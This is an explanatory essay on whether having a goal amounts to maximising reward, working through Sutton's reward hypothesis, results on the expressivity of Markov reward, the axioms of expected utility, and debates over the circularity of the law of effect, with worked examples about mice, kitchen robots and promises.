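# Is having a goal the same as maximising reward? Philosophical arguments about animals and artificial agents

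## What does it mean to say that goals are reward maximisation?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn to act well by trial and error. Each time the agent acts, the world changes and the agent receives a number, the reward, which scores how well things went. Over many attempts, the agent learns to act in ways that bring more reward. Engineers have trained game-playing programs, robots and language models this way, and psychologists and neuroscientists use much of the same mathematics to model how animals and their brains learn.

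In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that whatever people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising reward over time. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan observe in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that reinforcement learning researchers often presuppose this, although Sutton offered it as a hypothesis. A mouse that looks for cheese has a goal, if anything does. Whether having that goal is the same as maximising a numerical reward depends on what the number is and what the mouse does with it.

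### A mouse, a tone and a piece of cheese

Suppose a mouse lives in a box with a feeder at one end. Now and then a tone sounds. If the mouse then walks to the feeder, a hatch opens a moment later with a piece of cheese behind it. If it stays where it is, the tone stops and nothing else happens.

Reinforcement learning describes this scene as a series of steps. At each step the agent is in a state, which consists of the parts of its situation that affect what happens next, such as whether the tone is sounding or whether the mouse is waiting at the feeder. The agent takes an action, such as walking or staying. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward signal, which is a single number. In this example, the reward is 1 when the mouse gets the cheese and 0 at every other step. If the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, and not on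 how the agent got there, this is a Markov decision process.

A policy is a rule that says what the agent does in each state. "Walk when the tone sounds" is a policy, and so is "walk half the time". The return is the sum of the rewards from now on, usually with later rewards discounted. With a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, the return is

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

If γ is 0.9, a mouse that hears the tone and walks gets 0 on the first step and 1 on the second, so its return is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Murphy (2025), in the survey *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the agent's goal as choosing the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, where "expected" means the average over all the outcomes that could occur by chance.

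Discounting keeps the sum finite when an agent's life has no fixed end. For example, a reward of 1 at every step, forever, adds up to 10 if γ is 0.9. Discounting also changes what the agent aims for. A mouse might be offered one piece of cheese now or two pieces seven steps later. At γ = 0.9, the two later pieces are worth about 0.96, so a maximiser takes the single piece. At γ = 0.95, they are worth about 1.40, so it waits. The rewards are the same in both cases, so anyone who states a goal as a reward function has to state the discounting too.

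A value function is the agent's estimate of the return to expect from a state or an action. Value depends on policy, so the tone is worth 0.9 to a mouse that always walks, 0.45 to one that walks half the time and 0 to one that never moves. In *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, the philosopher Julia Haas uses making coffee to distinguish value from reward. Drinking the coffee is rewarding. Grinding the beans almost certainly is not, but it has a high value because it leads to drinking the coffee.

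The mouse does not start out knowing any of these values. One common way to learn them is temporal-difference learning, which Haas explains with an example of Sutton's about weather forecasts. On Monday a forecaster puts the chance of rain on Saturday at 90 per cent. On Tuesday the forecast for Saturday drops to 60. The forecaster could wait until Saturday to find out how good Monday's forecast was, but can also correct it on Tuesday, by moving it towards the newer one. The learner does the same with forecasts of reward:

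new V(state) = old V(state) + α × [reward + γ × V(next state) − old V(state)]

The part in square brackets is the reward prediction error, the gap between the agent's prediction and its better-informed estimate one step later. The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new one. In this example, α is 0.5, γ is 0.9, both values start at 0, and the mouse walks every time.

On the first trial, the mouse hears the tone and reaches the feeder. It gets no reward on the way and the feeder's value is still 0, so the error is 0 and the tone's value does not change. When the cheese arrives, the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the feeder's value rises by half of that, to 0.5. On the second trial, the feeder already has a value of 0.5 when the mouse reaches it, so the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 and the tone's value rises to 0.225. When the cheese arrives, the error is only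 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the feeder's value rises to 0.75.

| Trial | Error on reaching the feeder | Value of the tone afterwards | Error on getting the cheese | Value of the feeder afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

With more trials, the values settle at 0.9 for the tone and 1 for the feeder, and the errors shrink to zero. If the hatch jams on the fourth trial, the error at the feeder is 0 − 0.875 = −0.875. Errors of this kind resemble the firing of dopamine neurons, which is how the theory entered neuroscience in the 1990s. The same method can learn values for actions, and a mouse that compares 0.9 for walking with 0 for staying will walk.

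The tone has acquired a value even though the step from tone to feeder never brought any reward. On this model, the mouse has learned only two numbers, and neither records that there was cheese behind the hatch.

### From the law of effect to the reward hypothesis

The idea that reward shapes action predates the computer. In 1911 the American psychologist Edward Thorndike formulated the law of effect. Under this law, when an animal responds to a situation in a way that is closely followed by satisfaction, the response becomes more firmly connected with the situation and tends to recur when the situation does, while discomfort weakens the connection. Behaviourists such as Clark Hull and B. F. Skinner built theories and experimental methods on this law, and Skinner wanted to explain behaviour by its history of reinforcement, without appealing to purposes in the animal's mind. By 1948 Alan Turing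 had sketched a machine on similar lines, in which a pleasure stimulus made tentative choices permanent and a pain stimulus cancelled them.

Thorndike's law is about which responses will recur, and it does not imply that the animal is trying to get anything. The idea of maximising something came from optimal control, an engineering theory that Richard Bellman and others developed in the 1950s. The engineer picks a measure of how well a system is running and computes the controls that make that measure as large (or as small) as possible. The objective is explicit from the start, but for the most part nothing learns. Researchers fully joined the two traditions only in the late 1980s. In the combined theory, reward both changes the agent, as satisfaction does in Thorndike's law, and defines what counts as doing well, as the engineer's measure does in optimal control. Much of the confusion about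 the reward hypothesis comes from conflating these two roles.

Sutton's wording, which he and Andrew Barto repeat in the field's standard textbook, covers "all of what we mean by goals and purposes". On this hypothesis, every goal can be "well thought of" as maximising the expected cumulative sum of a scalar signal, the reward, that the agent receives. "Scalar" means that the signal is a single number, so an agent that cares about food, warmth and company must have them all on one scale. "Cumulative" means that the agent will give up reward now for more later, unless discounting makes the later reward worth less to it.

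The hypothesis depends most on the phrase "well thought of", which Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) define exactly in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over the courses that events might take, as the agent or its designer experiences them. The hypothesis then holds if, for any such preferences, some reward function and way of discounting rank policies in the same order as the preferences do. They show that this is true only for preferences that obey five axioms. This reading makes it possible to prove or refute the hypothesis. It also leaves out everything that happens inside the agent, since the two rankings can match whether or not anything computes a reward.

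Bowling and colleagues also explain why the hypothesis matters to computer scientists. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. On this definition, if all goals are reward maximisation, then solving reinforcement learning is enough to build an intelligent machine. They distinguish this claim from the later, broader thesis that "reward is enough" to account for intelligence and its associated abilities.

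### Outcome, signal and function

In ordinary speech a reward is a rewarding outcome, such as cheese, a medal or a pay rise, whereas in the theory it is a number, the reward signal. The word also often refers to the reward function, which is the rule that produces the number. A claim about reward can be true in one of these senses and false in the others.

Whether the sentence "the mouse's reward changed on Tuesday" is true depends on whether "reward" means the rewarding outcome, the reward signal or the reward function. Suppose that on Monday the mouse is hungry, eats its cheese and gets a signal of 1. On Tuesday it has already eaten, and identical cheese gives it a signal of 0.2. The signal has changed, but the outcome has not. The function has not changed either, provided the rule was always "1 for cheese when hungry, 0.2 for cheese when full". Now suppose instead that on Tuesday a change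 in the mouse's brain alters the signal it would get from a carrot, but no one ever puts carrots in its box. The function has then changed, even though every outcome and every signal is the same as before.

"The mouse wants reward" is also ambiguous. If "reward" means the cheese, this is a familiar claim. If it means the reward signal, this is a bold psychological claim that the mouse wants a number, or whatever in its brain plays the part of one, and that cheese is a means to it.

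The reward signal is also distinct from pleasure. Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* reports a 2023 public discussion in which Sutton and Haas considered this point, without agreeing on exactly how reward relates to pleasure and pain. Taha's summary treats pleasure and pain as biological signals of reward and value that can differ from the reward itself, as when an athlete endures painful training for the reward of achieving a goal later. The example shows how easily the senses of "reward" get mixed, since the athlete's reward is an outcome, the achieved goal, rather than a signal. If "reward" simply means achieving one's goals, then saying that all goals are reward maximisation means only that people with goals try to achieve them. The hypothesis has content when we can identify the reward without already knowing the goal.

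### Four claims under one name

People who say that goals are reward maximisation may mean any of four claims. The design claim is that for any goal a designer might conceive of for an agent, some reward function encodes it. Abel and colleagues interpret the hypothesis this way. The descriptive claim is that one can describe an agent's behaviour as maximising some reward function. The causal claim is that reward signals shape the behaviour of animals and trained machines. The constitutive claim is that having a goal is nothing more than maximising expected reward. Each claim can be true of a case in which the next is false.

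Suppose an engineer wants a robot mouse to fetch cheese. She sets a reward of 1 for fetching cheese and 0 for everything else. This fully captures what she wants, so the design claim holds for her. But the robot she builds is faulty. It chooses cheese over a seed, a seed over a nut, and a nut over cheese. No fixed rewards for the three foods can fit all these choices, because the first two require cheese to score higher than the nut and the third requires the opposite. The descriptive claim therefore fails for this robot, at least if rewards attach only to the foods. A defender of the claim could let the reward for cheese depend on which food is beside it, but would then have to explain what such a description is useful for.

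The descriptive claim holds for a thermostat, but the causal claim does not. A thermostat behaves as if it received a penalty of 1 for every degree the room is above or below 20, but no reward signal shaped what it does. Its switch is opened and closed by a strip of metal that someone bent in a factory.

A girl who practises the piano because her parents praise her illustrates the last pair. The praise makes her practise more, as the law of effect predicts. Thirty years later, her parents are dead and she is trying to get the slow movement of a sonata right. Reward signals help explain how she came to have that goal, so the causal claim holds. But it does not follow that having the goal consists in pursuing reward signals.

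A defender of the constitutive claim could reply that playing well has itself become rewarding to her, so she is still maximising reward, now in the form of a signal inside her brain rather than praise. That may be true, but it is a hypothesis about her brain, and without independent evidence of such a signal, "reward" is again just a name for whatever she is trying to do. Even if the signal occurs each time she plays well, that would not show whether she wants to play well because it produces the signal, or whether playing well produces the signal because it is what she wants.

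Computer scientists sometimes define goals in terms of reward and sometimes define reward in terms of goals. In Sutton and Barto's picture, reward comes from outside the agent and defines its goal. Murphy describes the agent's goal as maximising summed rewards, but on the following page draws an agent that already has a goal and computes its own rewards by comparing its present state with that goal. The difference may be a matter of convenience for someone who builds agents, but it is decisive for the constitutive claim, because if the agent needs a goal to work out its reward, the goal cannot consist in reward.

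### What an account of goals has to explain

A goal is about something. The mouse's goal is about cheese, and a person's might be about a marathon or their children's safety. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) argue that a reward of "7" means nothing by itself. Multiplying every reward in the mouse's box by 7 leaves the best policy unchanged. They compare rewards to the syntax of a language, the marks and the rules for combining them, and hold that rewards get their meaning from the preferences over behaviour that they stand for. This is reasonable, but it may not distinguish goals finely enough. Suppose one mouse gets its reward signal from cheese and another from the smell of cheese. As long as the two always occur together, both mice get the same rewards and do best with the same policy, yet it is natural to say they have different goals. To tell those goals apart,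 we have to look at what the reward function responds to, or at what each mouse would do if the smell came without the cheese.

Goals also guide action. Abel and Ho distinguish them from desires, which may never affect what anyone does, and from habits, which may not be rational. Goals combine with knowledge, so a runner who wants to avoid injury starts to stretch after learning that regular stretching helps. Goals also combine with one another, and Abel and Ho use a drawing of a rat to show that this differs from combining behaviours. A rat that wants a big cheese and a small blue one makes a detour to collect the blue one. A rat that wants the big cheese and a small pink one makes a different detour. Averaging the two routes may take the rat straight to the big cheese, so that it misses both small ones. A rat that combines the goals before working out a route collects all three.

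The reward hypothesis handles this case rather well. Unlike routes, reward functions can be added together sensibly. If we assign a reward to each cheese, the policy that maximises the total will collect all three, as long as the small ones are worth the walk. The hypothesis does less well with Abel and Ho's other example of a combined goal, running the Boston marathon without getting injured. To add the two parts together, we have to decide how much finishing is worth relative to avoiding injury, and a runner can have the goal without ever having decided that.

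The mouse can try to get the cheese and fail. Abel and colleagues quote Sutton and Barto's point that an agent can try to maximise a quantity without ever reaching the maximum, so the hypothesis allows for failure. How much failure it allows depends on where the reward function comes from. If an engineer wrote it beforehand, a robot that turns into a dead end has made a mistake. But if an observer infers it afterwards from behaviour alone, the same turn is evidence that the robot finds dead ends rewarding, and an ingenious enough observer can interpret every mistake as a success. The descriptive claim therefore needs some limit on which reward functions count, or nothing an agent does will be an error.

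Finally, a goal belongs to someone. Bowling and colleagues distinguish subjective goals, where the agent itself holds the preferences and can compute the reward from what it observes, from objective goals, where a designer holds the preferences and a separate agent does the learning. Their theorem covers both cases, which makes it more general but means that we cannot use it to determine whose goal it is. Sutton has suggested that this depends partly on the observer. According to *Rich Sutton*, Matuschak's notes on a post Sutton published in 2016, Sutton follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in holding that a system has a goal when thinking of it as having one is a useful way to understand its behaviour. On that view, the thermostat may well have a goal. Many people would say instead that only the person who set the dial wants the room at 20 degrees. If they are right, a machine can perfectly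 maximise a reward that fully captures its designer's goal and still have no goal of its own.

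## Can every goal be written as a reward function?

According to the design claim, a designer who knows what she wants from an agent can always find a reward function that conveys it. This is trivially true if she wants the agent to follow one fixed policy. As Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, she can give the agent +1 whenever it acts as the policy prescribes and −1 whenever it does not. But designers rarely want one exact policy. They usually find several ways of doing a job acceptable and others unacceptable, and they mind some failures more than others.

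In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) ask whether reward functions can convey goals like these. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learner, Bob, who will maximise whatever reward she gives him. In the simplest version, Alice's task is a set of acceptable policies, and a reward function conveys it if every acceptable policy earns a higher return than every unacceptable one. They consider only Markov reward functions, which depend only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. They prove that for some sets of acceptable policies, no Markov reward function meets this condition.

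### A robot that cooks two meals

Suppose an engineer wants a kitchen robot to cook lunch and dinner every day. It can make fish or meat at each meal, and she wants one of each per day, in either order. The robot alternates between two states, lunch and dinner, and has four policies. Say she sets a reward of 3 for fish at lunch, 1 for meat at lunch, 2 for fish at dinner and 4 for meat at dinner.

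| Policy | Acceptable? | Reward per day |
|---|---|---|
| Fish at lunch, meat at dinner | Yes | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| Meat at lunch, fish at dinner | Yes | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Fish at both meals | No | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| Meat at both meals | No | 1 + 4 = 5 |

The two acceptable policies earn a total of 10, and so do the two unacceptable ones. Each pair of policies uses each of the four rewards exactly once, so the totals would match whatever the rewards were. No choice of rewards can therefore make both acceptable policies earn more than both unacceptable ones, because the acceptable pair would then have the higher total. Discounting makes no difference, since it shrinks both dinner rewards by the same factor.

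The obstacle is quite general. If a policy falls short of the best, changing what it does in some single state will improve it. So if a reward function ranks a set of policies above all others, one can turn any policy in the set into any other by changing its action in one state at a time, without leaving the set. The robot cannot get from fish-then-meat to meat-then-fish this way without serving the same dish twice. Abel, Dabney and colleagues give another example, a robot on a grid whose task is to "always move the same direction". Always going left and always going up are both acceptable, but every policy in between mixes the two directions and so fails the task.

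Whether a reward function can convey a goal depends largely on what counts as conveying it. Suppose a robot serves fish or meat at each of two meals, and the engineer will accept anything except meat twice. A reward of 1 for fish and 0 for meat ranks the three acceptable policies above the unacceptable one, but a robot that maximises this reward will serve fish at both meals. If she adjusts the rewards so that the three acceptable policies tie, meat twice ties with them too. So she can rank the acceptable policies above the unacceptable one, but she cannot also reward them equally.

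To see how common such failures are, Abel, Dabney and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, in small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every condition they tried, some sets had no reward function, and failures became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from each other. This does not tell us how often real goals fail, since people do not draw their goals at random. Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that quickly finds a suitable reward function if there is one, and otherwise reports that there is none. To use it, the designer has to know the environment. A task may have a suitable reward function in each of two environments but no single one that works in both.

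### Four axioms and the goals that break them

Bowling and colleagues object to defining a goal as a set of policies, because that leaves the agent too little to work out. A mouse that wants cheese has to discover how to get it, but a policy already specifies how. They therefore define preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries that yield different histories with different probabilities. The environment determines which histories the agent can bring about, but is not part of the goal.

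The first four axioms come from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. The two showed in the 1940s that preferences obey these axioms exactly when some utility function u gives every history a number such that the preferred lottery is always the one with the higher expected utility.

**Completeness** means that for any two lotteries, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Abel and colleagues, in *Three Dogmas*, doubt that this holds for all values. They cite the philosopher Ruth Chang, who observes that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass. Happiness and justice may be like this, and so may two careers. Suppose a young woman can become a lawyer or a clarinettist, and thinks neither is better. If she were indifferent, an extra £500 a year for the lawyer would make her prefer law. For many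 people it would not, which suggests that they neither prefer one career nor are indifferent between them. A designer could still write a reward function that agrees with every comparison the woman does make, but it would also rank law against music, so it would encode a more definite goal than hers.

Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that completeness also fails for living things, because evolution keeps producing organisms in separate niches, such as grass and grasshoppers, that no single scale can rank. This is less convincing as an objection to the design claim, because we can say what a grasshopper wants without ranking it against grass. Hamidi and Deacon also say that they are not contesting the reward hypothesis on its own terms.

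**Transitivity** means that if someone prefers A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C. A smoker may violate it. At every point he would rather have one more cigarette than stop, since one cigarette makes no noticeable difference to his health, but he would rather never have smoked than have smoked a hundred thousand. His preferences run in a circle, like the choices of the faulty robot mouse. Bowling and colleagues hold that no coherent goal can be cyclical, and they distinguish what people want from the irrational ways they pursue it. That seems right here, since the smoker's circular preferences are a problem for him and hardly a goal that a designer would want to give a machine.

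**Independence** means that if someone prefers an apple to a banana, they also prefer a coin toss that gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to one that gives a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. A mother with one sweet and two children seems to be a counterexample. She does not mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. If she is indifferent between the two outcomes, independence rules out preferring the toss to either. A good reply in this case is that histories include actions, so "Ann got the sweet after a toss" and "Ann got the sweet because her mother picked her" are different histories, and the mother can prefer the first.

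The Allais paradox is harder to explain away. Many people prefer £1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of £1 million, a 10 per cent chance of £5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10 per cent chance of £5 million to an 11 per cent chance of £1 million. The two choices differ only in an 89 per cent chance that both options share, which pays £1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. Independence rules out this pair of preferences, because a part that both options share cannot affect which one is preferred.

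Limits on risk also violate independence. Hamidi and Deacon give the example of an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk of death within a limit. Suppose a mouse can forage in the meadow for 10 grams of seed with a 4 per cent risk of being eaten, forage under the hedge for 4 grams with no risk, or stay in its burrow and get nothing. Its overall risk must not exceed 2 per cent. The hedge is then better than the meadow, which is over the limit. But the preference reverses when each is mixed equally with the burrow. Half meadow and half burrow yields 5 grams on average at 2 per cent risk, which is within the limit, while half hedge and half burrow yields only 2 grams.

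The best plan for this mouse is to go to the meadow half the time and the hedge half the time, for an average of 7 grams at 2 per cent risk. No reward function can give this mixture a higher expected return than both of its parts, because its expected return is the average of theirs. The closest a designer can come is to subtract a penalty for risk. At 1.5 grams per percentage point, the meadow scores 10 − 6 = 4, the same as the hedge and every mixture of the two. A mouse with this reward function may choose the right mixture, but has no reason to prefer it to going to the meadow every day.

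**Continuity** means that if someone prefers A to B and B to C, some lottery between A and C is as good as B. Anyone who refuses ever to trade off a constraint appears to violate this. Let A be winning £2, B winning £1 and C the death of one's child. A parent who gives the child's life absolute priority will not accept any chance of C for an extra pound. Yet parents who say they have this priority still drive their child across town for an ice cream, which carries a small risk of a fatal crash, so absolute priorities are rarer in practice than they seem. A designer who wants one can often imitate it with a very large penalty. If the agent has finitely many options, some penalty is large enough to rank them all correctly, but new options may require a larger one.

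### When the past changes what is best

A utility function over histories is not yet a reward function in the usual sense. Rewards attach to single steps, and adding them up has to give the utility of the whole history. Bowling and colleagues show that this works if, and only if, the preferences also obey a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. They state it in terms of lotteries, but it is easier to follow in terms of utility. Take a step t and two histories, A and B, that might come after it. The axiom holds if putting t in front of both multiplies the difference between them by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1:

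u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

Now let B be the empty history, which has a utility of 0, and write r(t) for the utility of the step t by itself. For any history h that follows t, the equation becomes

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

The utility of a history is thus the reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest. This is the usual return, except that the discount, γ, can vary from step to step. The preferences also determine γ. For example, if getting cheese twice in a row is 1.9 times as good as getting it once, γ for that step is 0.9.

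Since γ(t) is never negative, earlier events can't reverse a preference about later ones. The kitchen robot's task fails this condition because the engineer prefers meat at dinner if lunch was fish, but fish if lunch was meat.

Promises work in the same way. Maria would rather stay at home on Saturday than help a friend move house, but if she promised on Monday to help, she would rather help. Her options on Saturday are the same in both cases, but the promise reverses her preference between them. Gratitude, apology and revenge also depend on the past, and so do many ordinary tasks. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) describes a robot that should bring coffee only if someone has asked for it and not yet received it, and one that should serve food only if its hands have stayed clean since they were last washed.

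How much someone values a sum of money can also depend on what they have already won. Suppose their utility is the square root of their total winnings. The first £100 is worth 10 to them, but the next £100 is worth only about 4.1, so no fixed reward for winning £100 is right both times. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a more general result. With a constant discount factor of at least 0.5, no reward function has a return that equals a risk-averse function of another reward function's return for every possible sequence of states and actions.

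Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh obtain almost the same equation from an axiom they call memorylessness, under which the past never affects which of two futures is better. In their version, the multiplier on the future can be greater than 1, so a step can make everything after it count for more, as when a backgammon player doubles the bet. Ordinary addition of rewards, with no multiplier, requires a stronger axiom, additivity, which implies that an agent can improve one part of its life without considering the others. A still stronger axiom, path-obliviousness, holds when only the starting and final states matter. Chess satisfies this axiom, but gymnastics does not because the judges score the whole routine, although rewards for each movement might still add up to the right score.

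### Goals about what could have happened

Some goals do not fit the framework because they are not about histories. Skalse and Abate consider the instruction "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". An agent can obey this without ever returning. For any particular environment, a designer can list the states from which return is possible and penalise the others. But no single reward function works in every environment, and making the list requires knowledge that reinforcement learning is supposed to do without.

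People have goals like this. John Locke imagined a man who sits happily in a room talking to a friend, unaware that someone has locked the door. His experiences and actions are the same as they would be if the door were open, so preferences over his histories cannot distinguish the two cases. Yet he may care a great deal about being free to leave.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues found a related case, in which the designer cares what the agent would do in a state it never reaches. For instance, she might want a robot that would call the fire brigade in a fire, even if the house never catches fire. Bowling and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that policies that produce the same histories are equally good. That assumption is reasonable for a robot that only has to get a job done, but less obviously right for someone whose goal is to be a loyal friend, which is partly a matter of what they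 would do if things went badly.

### Remembering more

A defender of the design claim can reply that in many of these examples the designer has left something out of the state. If the kitchen robot's state at dinner includes what it served at lunch, the engineer can give a reward of 1 whenever dinner differs from lunch. Both acceptable policies then earn 1 a day, and both unacceptable ones earn 0. Likewise, Maria's state can include an outstanding promise, and the gambler's can include his winnings so far.

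Taken to its limit, this reply covers every goal that obeys the first four axioms. The designer lets the reward for a step depend on the entire history h before it, and sets it equal to the utility that the step adds:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

These rewards sum to the utility of the whole history, so the fifth axiom is no longer needed. Bowling and colleagues note that the hypothesis then holds trivially, but that computing the reward may require a complete memory of the past.

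That memory greatly increases the number of states. A robot that makes two choices a day has 16,384 possible menus for a single week, and a learner that treats each as a separate state will hardly ever see the same state twice. The engineer's goal requires remembering only what the robot served at lunch, but someone has to know that this is the fact that matters. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gives a practical method, which runs a small machine with finitely many internal states alongside the environment and lets the reward depend on the machine's state as well. This handles many goals that involve the past, but not those that require unlimited counting. For example, no such machine can track whether a postman has visited two villages equally often if there is no limit on the length of his career.

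A reward function can encode a designer's goal perfectly even if the agent can't remember enough to achieve it. Bowling and colleagues allow the reward to depend on things that the designer observes and the agent does not, when the goal is the designer's. The engineer can therefore remember lunch and reward the robot correctly, even if the robot's state records only that it is dinner time. But suppose the robot has learned to cook fish at lunch and meat at dinner, and one day the fish is off. It serves meat at both meals, because its state at dinner doesn't record what it served at lunch. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* addresses this problem with algorithms that let the agent learn which features of the past to track.

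The more serious problem is that the hypothesis loses content. A designer using a Markov reward function can specify the value of a few kinds of step and leave the agent to discover which histories are best. But the formula above requires her to know how good every history is before she can calculate even one reward, so the rewards add nothing to the preferences she calculated them from.

### Keeping several scores

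Another reply is to replace the single reward number with a vector, a list of separate numbers for, say, food, safety and company. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue for this in *Scalar reward is not enough*, a response to Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, who defended the "reward is enough" thesis and held that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives.

A weighted combination is often not what people want. Suppose someone is choosing between three lives. One scores 10 for work and 0 for family, another 0 for work and 10 for family, and the third 4 for each. Many people would choose the third, but no weighted sum ranks it first. If the weights add up to 1, the third life scores 4 and at least one of the others scores 5 or more. Skalse and Abate prove a general result about rules that rank policies by the return they yield on each of several reward signals. A single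 reward function on the same states can reproduce such a ranking only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum. Except in degenerate cases, it cannot reproduce a rule that goes by the worst score, gives one signal absolute priority, or maximises one signal once another is high enough.

Several signals can also solve the problem of the two meals. Suppose one signal counts fish, the other counts meat, and a policy passes if it scores at least 1 a day on both. The two policies that the engineer wants are then the only ones that pass. Miura's *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) studies such cases and, according to Bowling and colleagues, shows that vector rewards are strictly more expressive than single ones.

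Vamplew and colleagues also argue that an agent is more flexible if it learns about food and safety separately. It can adapt at once when safety becomes more important, whereas an agent that has only received the sum of the two rewards has to learn again. They add that animals' drives work on different timescales, since pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days, and they conclude that a single signal could not combine these drives. That conclusion is too strong, because a reward function can give food more weight when the animal's state includes being hungry. Hamidi and Deacon, who are also critical of scalar reward, accept that it can handle changing weights in this way. They think the difficulty comes from drives that act as limits to stay within, like the mouse's risk budget, rather than from the number of drives.

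A vector reward gives the agent a list of scores, so the agent also needs a rule for choosing when the scores conflict. If the rule yields preferences that obey all five axioms, a single reward function would have worked just as well. If it does not, the agent has to give up at least one axiom, as Bowling and colleagues point out. Giving one up may be the right decision. Skalse and Abate list existing algorithms that learn to satisfy priorities, constraints and attitudes to risk that no Markov reward function can express, so a designer can reject the reward hypothesis and still use reinforcement learning.

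### Same preference, different goal

Abel and Ho compare rewards to the syntax of a language and preferences to its meaning. They see these results as showing how much different languages for goals can express. These languages include Markov reward, constraints, priorities, logical formulas about time, and "good enough" thresholds. Most of the others can express goals that Markov reward cannot, but Markov reward makes planning easy to compute.

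Their comparison also shows that goals with the same meaning can differ in form. Wanting to eat out less and wanting to cook at home more call for much the same behaviour, but it is easier to start planning from the second, because one can begin by thinking of a dish. Their rat with three cheeses can illustrate why form matters. Suppose two rats take the detour past the small blue cheese on the way to the big one. One is rewarded for each cheese, the other for each step along that route. In this maze, the same policy is best for both. If we then add a reward for the small pink cheese, the first rat works out a new route that takes in all three. The second is still rewarded for keeping to the old route, so it will fetch the pink cheese only if the new reward is greater than the rewards for the steps it gives up. It is natural to say that only the first rat wanted the cheese all along.

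The constitutive claim is therefore false if someone can have a goal that no reward function encodes, because having that goal cannot consist in maximising reward. But the claim could be false even if reward functions could encode every goal. Maria's promise is a counterexample if reward depends only on the latest experience. If reward can also depend on memory, a reward function can encode the promise. The remaining counterexamples are then goals that break one of the first four axioms, such as the mouse's risk budget, and goals about what could have happened, such as being free to leave the room.

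Showing that a reward function encodes a goal does not prove that having the goal is the same as maximising reward, just as translating everything a woman says into French does not prove that she thinks in French. Bowling and colleagues start from the goal and construct a reward function to match it. Their algorithm sorts histories by preference, finds the lotteries at which the preferences balance, and calculates the rewards and discounts from these. In a real animal, reward signals may instead come first and produce the preferences, but we cannot learn whether they do from a theorem about which preferences a reward function can match.

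## If behaviour can be described as maximising reward, has it been explained?

The design claim is about finding a reward function to encode a given goal. The descriptive claim starts with behaviour instead, and there is always a reward function that the behaviour maximises, because the method for conveying a single fixed policy works for any behaviour. An observer records what the agent does and awards +1 for each action that matches the record and −1 for any other, so the agent gets the highest possible score.

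This works for a mouse that walks to the feeder, a mouse that runs away from it, and a dead mouse, which earns +1 for every second it lies still. It also works for the faulty robot with circular preferences, as long as the reward can depend on which foods are on offer. It even works for a stone that someone drops from a bridge. If the observer awards +1 for each instant in which the stone accelerates downwards at 9.8 metres per second squared, the stone receives the maximum reward as it falls. One could fairly object that a stone does not act, since it has no alternatives, but then we need an account of what an agent is before we start talking about reward.

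An even simpler construction gives a reward of 0 for everything. All policies then earn the same, so whatever the agent does maximises reward. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, trace this result to early work on inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to infer a reward function from behaviour. Neither this function nor the +1/−1 function helps us predict where the mouse will go if we move the feeder. We have to know what the mouse will do before we can write down the +1/−1 function, and the zero function fits anything the mouse might do.

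### Is the law of effect circular?

Psychologists had much the same argument about the law of effect. To avoid mentioning the animal's feelings, Thorndike defined a "satisfying" state of affairs as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to attain. Postman (1947), in *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect*, observed that a critic could reword this as "The animal does what it does because it does it". He thought the parody was probably not quite fair, but he held that we can usually find out whether something satisfies an animal only by watching the animal learn, and that we cannot then cite the satisfaction as a cause of the learning.

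In *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect*, the psychologist Paul Meehl (1950) replied with a story about a Martian who has never felt a need and watches a rat in a T-shaped maze. At first the rat turns left and right about equally often, but after some trials it nearly always turns right. A right turn brings it to a cup of sunflower seeds, and also closer to a green wall, the North Pole and a dynamo across the campus. The Martian varies these things in a series of rats and finds that only the seeds make a difference, and much less of one to a rat that has just eaten.

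So far the Martian knows only that seeds strengthen right turns in this maze. It then gives hungry rats seeds for pulling a chain, pressing a lever or rolling a marble, and they come to do these things more often too, though they might not have. Meehl's "Weak Law of Effect" is the generalisation that whatever strengthens one learnable response will strengthen the others. It has exceptions, since it would be very hard to teach a starving cat to carry fresh liver across a room and leave it in a box. His "Strong Law" adds that animals learn nothing without a reinforcer of this kind. Meehl considered this generalisation rash but not empty, because an experiment could refute it.

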